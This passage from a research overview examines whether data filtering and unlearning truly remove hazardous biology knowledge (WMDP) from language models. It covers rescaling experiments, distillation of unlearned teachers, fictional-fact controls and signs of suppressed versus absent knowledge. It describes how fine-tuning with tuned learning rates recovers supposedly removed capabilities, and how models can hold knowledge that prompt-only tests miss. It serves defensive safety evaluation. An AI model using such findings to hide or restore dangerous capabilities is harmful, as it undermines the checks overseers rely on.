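The rescaled model gives the same outputs but learns differently. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling is equivalent to dividing the learning rate for the query weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the rate for the key weights by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 8$, each rate changes by a factor of 64.

Rosati and colleagues trained the unfiltered and strongly filtered models on some WMDP biology questions and tested them on others. The table shows each model's accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs.

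| Model | $\alpha$ | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that filtering may offer little resistance to fine-tuning once scaling is taken into account. The evidence is strongest on the questions used in training, but high scores there may only reflect memorised answers. On the other questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, though with so few runs the difference could be noise. A fairer comparison would use the best scaling for each model. Still, the unfiltered model with $\alpha = 1/24$ has all its original knowledge and relearned more slowly than the ordinary filtered one, so slow relearning can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate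 Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning settings matter. When enough learning rates were tried, none of the unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning of WMDP biology.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering requires a developer to identify the unwanted material before training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get a similar result after training. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's next-token probabilities.

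Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the teacher's probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the teacher learned it. But a student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

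This is a serious problem for tests that use only prompts, because the two students behaved almost identically on ordinary English and Korean text even though one had retained much more Korean. Unusual prompts might have revealed the difference, but the researchers didn't try any.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ignorant teacher with unlearned models. Students with fresh weights again relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A fresh student starts without the unwanted knowledge and learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights can reach the student only if it affects those outputs. If a teacher still gave the date of the Great Fire in one reply out of 25, a student could learn the date from it. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation worked less well after RMU, which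 left the teacher with more of the unwanted ability than the best teacher had.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched filtered retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

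On WMDP, the method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Invented authors and random birthdays

An easier way to test models on material they never learned is to invent the facts. The TOFU benchmark contains questions about fictional writers, and no one had written about them before the benchmark existed. Peleg and colleagues tested ten chat models on 100 of these questions, and none of the models answered any correctly. Deeb and Roger use randomly generated birthdays for the same purpose in multiple-choice tests.

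These controls catch prompts that leak answers and scoring rules that reward guesses, but they don't account for what a model can infer from related knowledge. Nothing else a model knows can help it work out a random birthday, whereas ordinary biology can help it infer some of the answers about hazardous biology. A prompt that encourages careful reasoning might therefore raise an ignorant model's WMDP score without raising its score on birthdays. A tester who used only birthdays as a control would then mistake inference for recovered knowledge.

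The biographies in *Hubble* are closer to the realistic case because they mix facts that a model could guess with facts that are hard to guess. Wei and colleagues chose each name to suit the person's nationality, so a model that had never seen a person's biography might guess their nationality from their name, but would be very unlikely to guess their identification number.

Testers of filtered models can't be sure that all the relevant material is gone from the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through the English documents its developers trained it on.

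### The signature of absence

A model that never learned a subject should learn it slowly, and should not improve on it after unrelated training or when given prompts with no relevant content. Slow learning is the least reliable of these signs. Models whose knowledge was suppressed during pretraining relearned it more slowly than models that never had it learned it, and rescaling slowed relearning without removing any knowledge.

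Failure to recover knowledge after unrelated training is better evidence that a model never learned it. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, whereas training on school mathematics restored most of what an RMU version of Llama 3 had lost. But the version trained to say "I don't know" gained little from the same mathematics training, which doesn't show that its knowledge was gone. Testers should therefore try several kinds of unrelated data and a range of learning rates.

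A model can't learn anything about a subject from a prompt with no relevant content, so a large gain from such a prompt, like the ELM model's gain from Hindi filler, is strong evidence of suppression. O'Brien and colleagues did not test filler on their filtered models, but those models are public, so other researchers could. The test should score answers without listing the options, because filler might also change how well a model exploits shortcuts in multiple-choice questions.
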